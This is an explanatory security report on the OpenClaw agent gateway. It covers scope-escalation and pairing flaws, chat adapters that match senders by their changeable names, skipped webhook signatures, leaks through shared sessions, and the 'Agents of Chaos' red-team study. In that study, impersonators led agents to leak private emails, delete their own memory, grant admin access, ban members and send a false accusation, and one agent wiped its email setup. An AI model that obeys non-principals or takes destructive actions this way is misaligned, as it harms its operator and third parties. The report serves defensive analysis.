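- GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) reports that token replacement could also create tokens for roles that nobody had approved.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-62218* (2026) describes a way around the role checks in the approval method itself, which lasted until version 2026.5.27.
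- GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) found that people with permission only to send the agent commands in a chat app could generate device-pairing codes.

Chat commands are a recurring weak point because the gateway carries them out on the caller's behalf. GitLab lists an earlier flaw that let a client with operator.write approve pending shell commands through a chat message. Calling the approval method directly required operator.approvals, but the chat command called it through an internal client with the gateway's own privileges.

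### Reconnections that widened access

Devices reconnect often, for example after a laptop wakes from sleep, and approving each reconnection would be a nuisance. OpenClaw began automatically approving requests for wider scopes on loopback so that local clients would not be disconnected, according to the change note in *fix(gateway): auto-approve loopback scope upgrades*. As a result, a device with only operator.read could reconnect with the shared secret and receive operator.admin, as GitLab's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026) reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026) lists 2026.3.25 as the fixed version.

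According to the current documentation, however, OpenClaw silently approves wider roles and scopes for trusted local connections by default, which looks like much the same behaviour. ClawJacked also relied on silent local approval, but browsers no longer qualify for it. OpenClaw justifies the default on the grounds that local programs and people who log in over SSH can usually read the shared token already. That reasoning is weaker for other users of the same computer, or for someone whose SSH key permits only port forwarding, and OpenClaw provides a setting that requires explicit approval in such cases. OpenClaw's scope reference states that paired devices never gain broader access silently, so an operator who relies on that promise should use the setting.

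Nodes had a similar problem. GitLab's *GHSA-5wj5-87vq-39xm* (2026) describes paired nodes that reconnected with a longer list of commands, including ones that run programs, without the administrator approval they should have needed.

All these flaws break the same rule: a server must derive permissions from its own record, never from the request. A request can safely ask for less than the record allows, but never for more. For a connection from a paired device, this means

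scopes in force = scopes requested ∩ scopes approved for the device,

where ∩ keeps only the items that appear on both lists. When one client issues a token for another device, the caller's own scopes matter as well:

scopes in the new token = scopes requested ∩ scopes approved for the device ∩ scopes held by the caller.

For this calculation, operator.admin counts as holding every scope. Ruth's script requested operator.admin, and the browser had approval for it, but the script held only operator.pairing. No scope was requested, approved and held, so the gateway should have refused the request.

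The pairing record also needs protection from the devices it describes. GitLab's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* (2026) reports that a reconnecting node could change the scope decision for its own approval by altering pairing data.

### Revoking access while a task is running

Suppose Ruth loses her phone, which holds both roles, and removes it from the gateway. The gateway can immediately close the phone's connections and reject its tokens. But one request from the phone might still be queued, another might be half finished, and a third might have set up a nightly job last week.

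OpenClaw rechecks a node's waiting request just before the model starts work on it, and pairing the phone again does not revive an old request. Work that has already started may finish. Revoking the phone's operator token removes a running task's permission to change schedules on the phone's behalf, but OpenClaw does not cancel existing schedules, so Ruth has to find and delete the nightly job herself.

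A check at the start of a task shows only that the caller had permission at that moment. The gateway could check again before every tool call, but stopping halfway might leave a folder partly moved or a backup incomplete. A shell command that is already running may continue for hours without another tool call to trigger a check. Ruth probably wants everything to stop if a thief has the phone, but she may prefer to let the work finish if she is only replacing an old one.

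Revocation has also failed outright. OSV's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) reports that before version 2026.5.26, a device whose node token had been revoked could regain node access through another open session. Removing a device leaves the shared token unchanged, so Ruth would have to replace that too if the phone had stored a copy.

### One trust domain for all the operator's machines

OpenClaw treats the gateway and its nodes as a single trust domain, so anyone with full authority over the gateway has the operator's authority on every node. An attacker who takes over Ruth's gateway can run commands on her laptop and on any other computer she has paired to run them. The laptop's default approval settings would not stop this, and an administrator may be able to loosen stricter settings through the gateway, as in the attack that exploits CVE-2026-32922.

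This design is reasonable when one person owns all the machines. Ruth paired her laptop so that the agent could run commands on it, and if the agent had to ask her to approve every command, it couldn't run a backup while she slept. Stricter boundaries between her machines would also give her more rules to maintain, and she might get them wrong.

The argument against pairing is that the gateway is probably the most exposed of these machines. It processes messages and emails from strangers, while the laptop might do nothing riskier than store her employer's files. Pairing them makes those files only as safe as the gateway.

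Attacks can also travel in the other direction, from a node to the gateway. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41378* describes how, before version 2026.3.31, a paired node could run code on the gateway by sending the agent requests that had unrestricted access to the gateway's tools. An attacker who compromised one paired laptop could therefore have reached the gateway and then every other node. OpenClaw responded by restricting the tools available to requests from nodes, so it now enforces a boundary inside what it calls one domain.

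Red Hat's OpenShift, a platform for running software in containers, can issue narrower machine identities. It uses SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE, which issues the identities. Red Hat recommends giving each part of an AI system its own short-lived identity, backed by evidence of what the program is. The parts then authenticate each other on every connection, and a policy specifies which parts may call which others. In a system like Ruth's, the laptop could accept commands from the program that handles tool calls and refuse them from the Slack adapter. An attacker who took over only the adapter could not command the laptop directly. Short lifetimes also help with revocation, because a stolen credential soon expires even if nobody notices the theft.

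These identities would not stop an attacker who took over the program that handles tool calls, because the laptop has to carry out that program's commands. They also require a service to issue the identities and someone to write the policies, which is a lot of work for one person with two computers. OpenClaw instead recommends running separate gateways for machines that need strong isolation, either under different operating-system accounts or on different hosts. Ruth could pair the laptop with a second gateway that has no connection to Slack or her email, but her current agent could then no longer run the backup.

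## Recognising who sent a chat message

Most of Ruth's requests come from Telegram. The Telegram app on her phone connects to Telegram's servers, not to the gateway, and the Telegram adapter gets the sender's account from those servers. These requests therefore do not involve device keys or scopes. The platform relies on Telegram to identify Ruth and on Slack to identify her colleagues.

An adapter handles each event in five steps:

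1. It receives the event. Some adapters ask the service for new messages, and others wait for the service to deliver them to a webhook.
2. It verifies that the service sent the event. An adapter that asks for messages opened the connection itself, so it knows where the answer came from. Anyone who can reach a webhook can send it a request, so the adapter has to check a signature or a secret.
3. It extracts the sender's identifier. An event often contains several candidates, such as an account number, a username and a display name.
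4. It compares the identifier with the operator's allowlist or with the record of approved pairings.
5. It either drops the message or computes a session key and passes the message to the gateway.

Even a correct comparison at step 4 does not establish who sent the message if an outsider forged the event or the adapter picked the wrong field at step 3.

### Rules for private messages and groups

OpenClaw has four policies for direct messages, which an operator can set separately for each service:

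| Policy | What happens when an unknown sender writes |
|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | The bot replies with a code and ignores the message until the operator approves the sender |
| Allowlist | The adapter blocks the message and offers no code |
| Open | The agent answers, provided that the allowlist also contains a wildcard |
| Disabled | The adapter ignores all private messages, including those from known senders |

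The open policy needs two settings to agree. If Ruth selects it but her allowlist names particular people, only those people get through.

A pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour. If Ruth's colleague Dana tells her the code in person, Ruth can approve that code and be fairly sure she is admitting Dana. Ruth can also approve requests from a list on the control page, but she has to recognise Dana's account from the sender ID and the details beside it. OpenClaw keeps at most three pending requests for each bot account and ignores any others, so requests from three strangers could block Dana's for up to an hour.

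If the installation has no command owner when Ruth approves a sender from the command line, OpenClaw makes that sender the owner, who can change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve shell commands. Later approvals allow only private messages, so Ruth should approve her own account before Dana's. On the control page, making a sender the owner is a separate choice from approving them. For a bot with a single owner, OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* recommends the allowlist policy with the owner's numeric ID, so that access doesn't depend on past approvals.

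In a group, the adapter checks whether the operator has allowed the group and the sender, and then whether the message mentions the bot. By default, Telegram groups now stay blocked until the operator lists them. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation said the bot could respond in any group if the operator had listed none, although it still filtered the senders. Requiring a mention keeps the agent out of conversations that don't concern it, but doesn't verify the sender's identity, since any member can type the bot's name. A reply to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention, but the adapter still blocks it if the sender isn't on the allowlist.

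Lists of groups and lists of people are easy to mix up, and OpenClaw warns operators against putting a group's ID in the list of senders. According to the vulnerability tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, OpenClaw itself had a related bug from version 2026.3.22 until version 2026.6.6, where the ID of a WhatsApp group could pass the check against a list of senders with elevated rights.

### Matching a name instead of an account

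The most common error in this part of OpenClaw was to compare the allowlist with something the sender could change. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations usually run on their own servers, supplies two labels for each sender. The server assigns actor.id when it creates the account and never changes it. The other label, actor.name, is a display name that the user can edit.

Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce the function that compared these labels with the allowlist. It tried the ID first and, if that failed, the display name. Suppose Ruth had allowed the account whose ID is "alice". Any other user of the same server could have passed the check by changing their display name to "alice", even though Ruth had correctly listed an ID.

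The function also returned whether it had matched an ID, a name or a wildcard, so its developers evidently meant to accept names. The fix removed the display name from the function's inputs and the name match from its possible results, so any leftover code that expects a name match now causes a compile error. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 but limits it to an optional plugin, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.6.

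Telegram gives every account a permanent numeric ID and lets its holder choose a username. The holder can give up the username, and someone else can then claim it. OpenClaw's documentation used to present usernames as valid allowlist entries, so an operator who listed @alice admitted whoever held that name at the time. An attacker would have had to wait for the name to become free, which may be why OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) lists a score of only 6.9 on the same scale. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw's Telegram adapter has accepted only numeric IDs.

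OpenClaw's automated tests had enforced the old behaviour in both adapters. One Telegram test checked that the adapter allowed group messages from senders listed by username. The fix renamed the test and changed it to check that the adapter blocks these messages, so the expected number of handled messages went from one to zero. Before the fix, a developer who removed name matching would have seen a test fail and might have concluded that the removal was a mistake.

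Rejecting usernames would also have locked out people whom operators had legitimately approved. OpenClaw therefore extended its repair command to look up which Telegram account holds each listed username and replace the name with that account's numeric ID. The repair needs the bot's token and can fail. Telegram can only report who holds a username now, so if Alice gave hers up in January and a stranger took it, the repair writes the stranger's ID into the allowlist, where it looks like a properly secured entry. An operator should confirm each new ID with the person it should identify.

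### How the error came back

Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories of this kind in their February sample, affecting services that include Discord, Google Chat, Feishu and iMessage. Some adapters used a permanent identifier but compared only part of it. Matrix is a network of independently run servers, so "alice" on one server and "alice" on another can be different people. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes an adapter that accepted a matching user name without checking the server. OpenClaw's voice-call extension had a similar flaw. It compared only the ends of phone numbers, so a caller whose number ended in the same digits as an approved one could match. AISLE, a security company, found this flaw with an AI-based analyser, and it received a critical rating.

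OpenClaw first added a warning about name-based Discord allowlists to its audit command but kept name matching available (*fix(security): warn on Discord name-based allowlists in audit*). A later change, *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, turned name matching off unless the operator enabled a setting labelled dangerous.

IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, used an AI-driven tool to search OpenClaw for repetitions of its earlier flaws. He found the identity error in five more places, so attackers still had a way in. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* locates these errors in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams, and traces them to how those adapters prepared their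 allowlists at startup.

Suppose Ruth had written Dana's name in the Slack allowlist instead of her ID. When the gateway started, the adapter would have looked up the name in Slack, stored the ID it found, and compared senders' IDs with it from then on. If another member had changed their display name to Dana's before a restart, the lookup could have returned that member's ID, and the adapter would then have consistently identified that member as Dana. A test of the comparison alone would have passed, because the mistake happened before any message arrived.

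The Telegram repair makes the same kind of lookup, but only when an operator runs it. The startup lookup could run again at every restart, so an attacker only had to change a name and wait for one. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) and *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) list 2026.5.3 as the first stable release with a fix for Slack and Zalo, respectively. The Discord fix followed in 2026.5.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026). IANS reports that the maintainers addressed all five findings by requiring matches on IDs.

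### Checking that the service sent the event

A webhook handler can establish where an event came from if it shares a secret key with the service. Many services use an HMAC, a short code computed from the key and the message:

tag = HMAC(key, message).

The service sends the tag with the event. The adapter computes its own tag from the message it received and accepts the event only if the two match. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag, and changing any part of the message makes the old tag invalid. Telegram instead sends the same secret in a header with every event. Telnyx, a telephone service, signs events with a private key, and the adapter checks the signature with the matching public key.

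Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories in which an adapter skipped or weakened this step. GitLab describes several of them:

- The Telegram adapter accepted unverified events if the operator had turned on webhooks without setting a secret. An outsider who could reach the address could put Ruth's own account number in a forged message, so matching numeric IDs gave no protection. Telegram webhooks are off by default.
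- The Telnyx handler accepted unsigned events if the operator had not configured the public key.
- The handler for Twilio, another telephone service, skipped the signature check when the operator enabled an option for the free version of ngrok, a tunnel that forwards internet traffic to a local computer.

The BlueBubbles handler described earlier, which accepted any request from a loopback address, had the same weakness.

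These exceptions were meant to keep the software working in awkward setups. Twilio's signature covers the web address that Twilio called, but a gateway behind a tunnel may receive the request at a different address, so a genuine event can fail the check. Configuring the gateway with its public address solves the problem, whereas skipping the check also admits every forged event. OpenClaw's documentation described the Twilio option as "less secure", which Suwansathit and colleagues consider too mild. They recommend checking signatures without exceptions for proxies or loopback. Their list of affected services includes Discord, but OpenClaw rejects reports of missing Discord webhook signatures, saying its code has no such webhook.

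OpenClaw could apply the wrong account's allowlist to a genuine Google Chat event. If an operator had several accounts on one webhook address and an event passed verification for more than one of them, OpenClaw could use the first match, even if the message was meant for another account.

### Private approval that spread to groups

Suppose Ruth approves her neighbour Omar to message the agent privately. Both are in a residents' group where only Ruth may give the agent instructions, and Omar's private approval should not change that. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026) reports that in the iMessage adapter, a private approval could also satisfy the group's allowlist. GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026) describes the same confusion in group message handling more generally.

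According to OpenClaw's Telegram documentation, private and group approvals have been separate since version 2026.2.25. However, OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026) and GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) list that version as vulnerable for Signal and BlueBubbles. In the BlueBubbles adapter, the group check fell back on the pairing record, so a sender could pass even if the operator had never listed them for the group.

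The BlueBubbles advisory treats this as a limited inconsistency, and OSV scores the Signal flaw at only 3.7. Those judgements are fair if Omar could already make the same requests in private. The leak would matter more if Ruth had restricted the tools in his private chat, as OpenClaw's current settings allow, but not in the group.

GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) records that approval on one bot account could also admit the same sender to another. Ruth might run one bot for the residents and another for her own accounts, and Omar's approval for the first should not cover the second. In Slack, a bot open to all private messages also accepted privileged slash commands from anyone who could write to it, because the handler treated permission to send messages as permission to give commands. Telegram bots had a related flaw. Pressing a button attached to a bot's message could mark the user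 as authorised before the adapter checked the list of people allowed to give commands, according to GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026).

### Whether one shared check would have prevented the flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues place about a quarter of their advisories at the channel adapters, and blame the lack of common security code among the 15 adapters. They argue that one shared function for choosing the sender's identity would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws.

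The later history supports part of this argument. The Telegram adapter required numeric IDs from version 2026.2.14, but the Slack adapter could still admit a stranger who had changed their name until 2026.5.3. If the two adapters had used the same code to build and check their allowlists, one fix could have covered both.

It is less clear that shared code would have prevented the error. OpenClaw's developers offered name matching as a convenience, documented it and tested for it. They could have built it into a shared function, which would have made every adapter vulnerable. Some of the code was already shared. The architecture that Suwansathit and colleagues describe includes a common file for checking allowlists, but a common check cannot detect that an adapter has passed it a display name instead of an ID.

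Someone also has to decide which field to trust for each service. IRC, an older chat system, has no permanent account number that every adapter can rely on. OpenClaw recommends matching a combination of nickname, user name and host, which is harder to copy than a nickname alone but can change when a person connects from elsewhere. A shared function that ran only when a message arrived would also have missed the startup lookups.

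The paper's wider proposal is stronger. It would require every new adapter to meet a common security interface, with shared webhook tests. Similar tests could cover identities. For example, a test could rename an unapproved account to match an approved one, restart the adapter and check that it refuses the sender. This would have caught the Slack flaw whether or not the adapters shared code. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses across over 20 messaging platforms by 18 March 2026. The causes it lists include changeable names, missing webhook verification and confusion between privilege levels. A function that only chose the right identifier would have left many of these bypasses open.

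### What a correct check leaves open

A verified event with a permanent identifier establishes which account sent a message, but not who was using it. A thief with Ruth's unlocked phone can write to the agent as Ruth, and removing the phone from the gateway's list of devices won't stop him, because the Telegram app never used a device token. Ruth has to end the phone's Telegram session or take her own number off the allowlist. The adapter also can't distinguish Ruth from someone who hijacks her Telegram account from another country. If that account is also the command owner, sending it a confirmation request offers little protection, since the intruder can approve it.

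The service can also identify the wrong person. The administrator of a Nextcloud server controls the system that assigns its IDs, so an operator who accepts messages from that server is also trusting its administrator. For phone calls, a valid Twilio signature shows that Twilio reported a certain caller number, but callers can fake the number that the telephone network displays. OpenClaw's example WhatsApp allowlist contains a phone number, and a telephone company may eventually give a cancelled number to a new customer. A phone number, much like a Telegram username, therefore identifies an account only while the same person keeps it.

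Even when the adapter is correct, a familiar display name in the conversation can still mislead the model. *Agents of Chaos*, a study covered in the next section, tested this directly.

Finally, the sender of a message may not be its author. If Ruth forwards a stranger's message to the agent, the adapter correctly identifies Ruth and lets the stranger's words through. OpenClaw separates who may trigger the agent from whose text the model may see, and by default it restricts only the first. Quoted replies, thread history and forwarded details reach the model even if their authors are not on the allowlist. An operator can limit this material to approved senders, with an optional exception for a message that someone explicitly quotes. But if Ruth copies the stranger's words into her own message, the event does not record another author, so the adapter cannot filter them out.

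## Sessions, and several people sharing one agent

The session key determines which conversation an accepted message joins. According to langcraft-flux's *Session Management*, a guide to OpenClaw's code, the key can depend on the agent, the messaging service, the bot account, the sender or group, and a setting called dmScope. The calculation involves no randomness, so the same person writing in the same place always gets the same key.

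wowsuchbot's *OpenClaw Tutorials* gives agent:main:telegram:group:-1001234 as an example for a Telegram group. Here "main" is the agent's name and the number identifies the group. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, every group has its own conversation and every run of a scheduled job starts a new one. Private messages work differently, because they all join a single conversation. IT-Huset's *Session Management* shows the form of its key, which for this agent would be agent:main:main. It contains neither the sender nor the service.

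The dmScope setting changes how the gateway groups private messages:

| Value | Private messages that share a history |
|---|---|
| main (the default) | All of them, whoever sent them |
| per-peer | Those from one sender ID, on any service |
| per-channel-peer | Those from one sender on one service |
| per-account-channel-peer | Those from one sender on one service to one bot account |

A per-peer key contains the sender's ID but not the service, so two people with the same account number on different services could share a history. OpenClaw recommends per-channel-peer when several people write to an agent. Ruth would then have separate conversations on Telegram and Slack unless she linked her two accounts.

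The agent's tool profile sets which tools it can use to handle a message, and rules for the group, the model provider, the sandbox and the individual agent can each remove some of them. The agent can therefore have fewer tools when handling a message in the residents' group than when handling one Ruth sends in private.

### Two senders in one history

Suppose Ruth has approved her neighbour Omar to message the agent privately on Telegram and has not changed dmScope. In the morning she asks the agent to draft a letter to her doctor. In the afternoon Omar asks it what it has been working on. Both messages have the key agent:main:main, so the model receives Ruth's request and the letter along with Omar's question. A helpful answer could easily describe them.

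No check failed here, since Telegram identified Omar correctly and Ruth had approved him. Omar's messages can also affect Ruth's requests, because they stay in the history and the model reads them before it handles her next one.

The default suits a single user, who can start a task on her phone and continue it from another app. OpenClaw's documentation warns that if several people share the agent, one user's private messages would be visible to another. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* makes the same criticism, saying that OpenClaw was designed for exactly one user. With per-channel-peer, Omar's messages get a key containing his own account number, and the runtime no longer loads Ruth's letter when he writes.

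Even with separate histories, all the agent's conversations use the same memory files, so a fact the agent saved while talking to Ruth may still reach Omar. An optional setting also lets the agent search its other private conversations. OpenClaw intends that setting for a personal or fully trusted agent, and turning it on would undo much of the separation that per-channel-peer provides.

The parts of a session key are not secret, so anyone who knows the agent's name and Ruth's Telegram number can work out the key to her conversation. If the gateway gave a history to anyone who supplied its key, per-sender sessions would prevent accidental leaks but not deliberate access. The gateway has to use another check, such as the caller's scopes, to decide who can read a history. For this reason, OpenClaw closes reports that treat the key as a failed access control. It also rejects reports that an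 operator can read another user's history on a shared gateway, because it considers this normal.

### One trust boundary per gateway

That position follows from the rule in OpenClaw's security documentation that each gateway has one trust boundary. OpenClaw supports a gateway used by one operator or by a team whose members trust each other, and prefers that the gateway have its own operating-system account or machine. It does not support a gateway shared by people who might attack one another.

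Under this rule, more people count as trusted than an operator might expect. Anyone who can change the gateway's configuration or stored state is a trusted operator. So is anyone who logs in with operator access, because OpenClaw treats that access as a role in running the whole gateway, not as one customer's account. People who can only send messages still share the agent's authority to use any tools it has.

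The agent has one set of permissions for everyone who uses it. When Dana asks in Slack for a file from Ruth's home computer, the command runs under the account that runs the gateway. That account is permitted to read the file, so the operating system allows it. Unless the gateway has removed or confined the tool before the model runs, only the model's judgement distinguishes Dana's request from Ruth's.

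### What session tools can read

The agent also has tools for working across conversations. They can list sessions, read a transcript, search the text of many transcripts, and send a message to another session. A visibility setting limits their reach:

| Level | Sessions within reach |
|---|---|
| self | The current one |
| tree | The current one and those of the sub-agents it started |
| agent | All sessions of the same agent |
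| all | Sessions of every agent on the gateway, where the rules between agents allow it |

OpenClaw has changed how far its session tools reach by default. Before version 2026.2.15, they reached further than some operators intended and could expose one user's transcripts to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-27004* (2026) scores this at 6.9 but says the practical impact was limited where one person used the agent. A later edition of OpenClaw's *Session tools* gave the default as `tree`. OpenClaw's *Release notes* then announced that, unless an operator had chosen a level, agents with session tools could now read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. The notes told people with shared gateways to review their settings before upgrading.

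The current default is `all`, and messaging between agents is on, so an agent that runs outside a sandbox can reach every session on the gateway. A sandboxed session can access only itself and its sub-agents, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. OpenClaw does not consider the default a vulnerability. Its audit command reports the default as informational unless the command finds other signs that people with different levels of trust share the gateway.

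This weakens the protection that Ruth gained from `per-channel-peer`. The runtime no longer gives the model her letter when Omar writes, but if his conversation has session tools and no sandbox, he can ask the agent to search for it. The tool removes text that looks like a password or token and shortens long messages, but that would not protect a letter about her health. Ruth needs the level set to `self` or `tree`, because `agent` would still allow the search when she and Omar talk to the same agent.

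OpenClaw does consider who is asking in one case, when several signed-in people have contributed to the same turn. It then requires the session tool to name one of them, and that person's authority determines which sessions the tool may reach. OpenClaw rejects names it does not recognise and people whose access has ended.

### Named roles and shared sessions

An operator can assign named roles to signed-in people. A role specifies which agents a person may use, what they may do with other people's sessions, whether their own new sessions must run in a sandbox, and the maximum set of scopes they can have. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that a role can only narrow the scopes that a connection already has. If Dana's browser has permission to read, write and answer approval requests, but her role allows only reading and writing, she cannot answer approval requests.

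OpenClaw calls these roles guardrails for collaboration and says they do not isolate tenants. They control what Dana can ask of the gateway, but anyone allowed to write to an agent can still ask it to act, and it will use the gateway's files and credentials. Requiring a sandbox narrows this considerably, because sandboxed file and shell tools work in a private workspace by default. Roles are off unless the operator configures them, and everyone who logs in with the shared token appears as the same person. Roles apply to signed-in profiles, so a limit on Dana's browser connection does not necessarily limit what she asks in Slack.

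Version 2.0 made sharing more prominent. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) summarises a report in The Register that says the release added shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent in the same context. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, each shared session now has a creator, who never changes; an owner, who can hand the work to someone else; and a list of participants. The creator controls sharing and can let others write, only read, or only suggest messages. If Ruth accepts a suggestion from Dana, it runs with Ruth's access and counts as Ruth's message.

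The gateway enforces some of these rules. If Ruth removes Dana from a session, the gateway stops Dana's running work there, including commands and sub-agents, whereas a removed device's running tasks may finish. But when two people write during the same turn, the gateway can merge their input, and the transcript may not show who wrote which part. In that case, a later investigation could establish that Dana took part, but not that she requested a particular deletion. OpenClaw describes ownership and visibility in the sidebar as usability features, and says that everyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it can do.

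### A gateway for each tenant

OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. Its experimental Fleet tool creates what OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls a cell, which is a complete gateway in its own container, with its own credentials, workspace, chat accounts and stored history. Each cell has a separate network, so it cannot connect directly to another cell's address. If Ruth gave Omar a cell, he could search every session on it without finding her letter, because the letter would be in a database that his gateway cannot open.

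Cells protect tenants from each other but not from the host's administrator, who can read their data and enter their containers. OpenClaw suggests stronger containers or small virtual machines for riskier work, and separate machines for tenants who are hostile or do not trust the same administrator. A company can also build tenant isolation itself. Trilogy AI's *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a system on Amazon's cloud that gives every user a separate container, storage volume and set of secrets.

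The main drawback for a chat product is that cells cannot share a chat account. Ruth and Dana would need two bots in their Slack channel, and neither bot would have a record of what the other had done. Separation also prevents the shared work they wanted the agent for.

Other platforms try to separate tenants within one installation. GoClaw, the port of OpenClaw to Go, advertises separate workspaces and sessions for each user, backed by PostgreSQL. Tracecat, which runs customers' workflows and agents on shared infrastructure, documents its design in more detail. It authenticates every request before it looks up the tenant, then limits its database queries to that tenant's data. An agent can discover only the tools that the user's identity and workspace allow. A trusted proxy outside the sandbox checks most calls again before they run, so the model cannot gain access to a tool by making up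 a call to it.

One missing filter in such a program could expose another tenant's rows. PostgreSQL can also enforce the tenant rule inside the database, and Tracecat supports this, but the feature is off by default. It also would not stop an attacker who could run arbitrary database commands as the application, because those commands could change the tenant setting. Such a platform can offer finer sharing than separate gateways, but every query and background job must enforce the boundary. OpenClaw's rule avoids that work by leaving the boundary outside the program.

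### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when people without authority over OpenClaw agents could talk to them freely. Twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks in February 2026, and many tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents were on two Discord servers and had their own email accounts. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

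Each agent ran on its own cloud virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files. On that machine it had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. It had no limits on its tools and could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions.

The study consists of eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attack failed. It was meant to show that certain failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they do.

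Some agents have obeyed people who were not their operator. Researchers asked two agents, Mira and Doug, to list files, run commands and transfer data. The agents did most of this, even when it had no apparent benefit for their operator. Another researcher told a third agent, Ash, that he urgently needed some emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

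The refusals were inconsistent. Doug declined to arrange a meeting with Andy but revealed Andy's private email address in doing so. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number when asked directly, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. When one researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they had the same operator and underlying model. The two agents later compared their experiences on Discord and settled on the more cautious policy.

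A researcher whom Ash had already refused tried to impersonate its operator, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris" and asking again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. It complied with instructions to shut down, delete the files containing its memory and configuration, and give someone else administrative access.

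Discord supplied the correct ID in both channels, but only the first channel's conversation contained the evidence that showed why the ID mattered. Because the sessions were separate, the agent did not see that warning in the second channel, although the same separation would have kept Ruth's letter from Omar. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the operator's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs correctly every time. A check in the gateway's code would not depend on the model or the conversation.

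After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to report a fake emergency. Ash emailed its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

Other cases also involved people without authority. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules stored in an online document that he could edit, and Ash later removed members from the Discord server because the rules listed them as banned. Another asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email setup, which cut off its own access and left the message on the mail server.

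Some impersonations failed. A researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from an unfamiliar email address, claiming to be the real Andy and that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim, but they confirmed their view by asking the Discord account, and an impostor using it would have given the same answer. Several researchers had also failed to impersonate an operator before one succeeded.

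### OpenClaw's reply

Steinberger responded to the study in a post on the OpenClaw website. He objected that the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, then presented the results as what users get by default. He also wrote that the design assumes "one trusted person per agent", so anyone who shares an agent with people they do not trust also shares its tools. He described this as the intended design, not a hidden authentication flaw. He recommended that groups and companies use separate agents and credentials for each trust boundary and turn on sandboxing.

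Shapira and colleagues have accepted much of the first objection. In a revised text, they state that the permissions departed from the defaults and that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They now describe the setup as a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. It is therefore wrong to cite the study as a test of a standard installation.

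However, the permissions explain less than the reply suggests. Administrator rights were unusual, but OpenClaw's documentation now describes running shell commands without approval prompts as the default for a trusted operator. Some of the failures also did not require shell access. Jarvis could disclose the Social Security number because it could read the mailbox, an ordinary permission for a personal assistant. Ash needed only an email account to spread the false accusation.

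The second objection is stronger. If everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, the researchers who obtained files from Mira were using access that the operators had given them. On OpenClaw's terms, they crossed no boundary. Their results are still evidence about whether a model can substitute for that boundary by recognising its owner and turning other people away. The agents sometimes did this, but Doug and Mira gave opposite answers to the same request, and Jarvis's answer depended on the wording. These results come from a few conversations with two models that were current in February 2026, so they do not show how often a newer model would fail. They do show that relying on an agent to recognise its owner is a poor basis for letting other people message it.

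Impersonation would also still partly work. OpenClaw's default policy for private messages would have required approval for an unknown sender, so a complete stranger would probably not have got as far, but an approved sender would have. Omar could change his Telegram display name to "Ruth" and ask the agent to delete its memory, and the adapter would correctly let the message through because he has permission to write. OpenClaw's code now reserves some actions for the operator, including finding and writing to outside conversations through the gateway's chat accounts. This protects those actions whatever name Omar uses, but not a file that the agent can delete with its ordinary tools.

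### Whether the rule suits group chat

OpenClaw's statements differ on how many people should share an agent. Steinberger's reply allows only one, while the security documentation allows a team whose members trust each other. *Team setup* is more encouraging in tone, calling group chats "a first-class deployment" and explaining how a whole team can use one gateway. But it repeats the rule about a single trust boundary and tells users who don't trust each other to use separate gateways.

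A good argument for the rule is that Ruth can understand it without studying a table of permissions. It also doesn't lead users to expect a separation that the program might not enforce, since the agent's tools all run with the same credentials. An agent that treats everyone alike gives no new access to three people who already share a server and its passwords.

Most chat groups are less uniform than that, since colleagues who are "mutually trusting" may still need different access. Ruth trusts Dana to see the team's calendar and to know when a backup has run, but has never given Dana her mailbox password. Someone may later add a contractor to a workplace channel without realising that this grants access to the agent's tools. An intruder who takes over one member's Slack account gets that access too.

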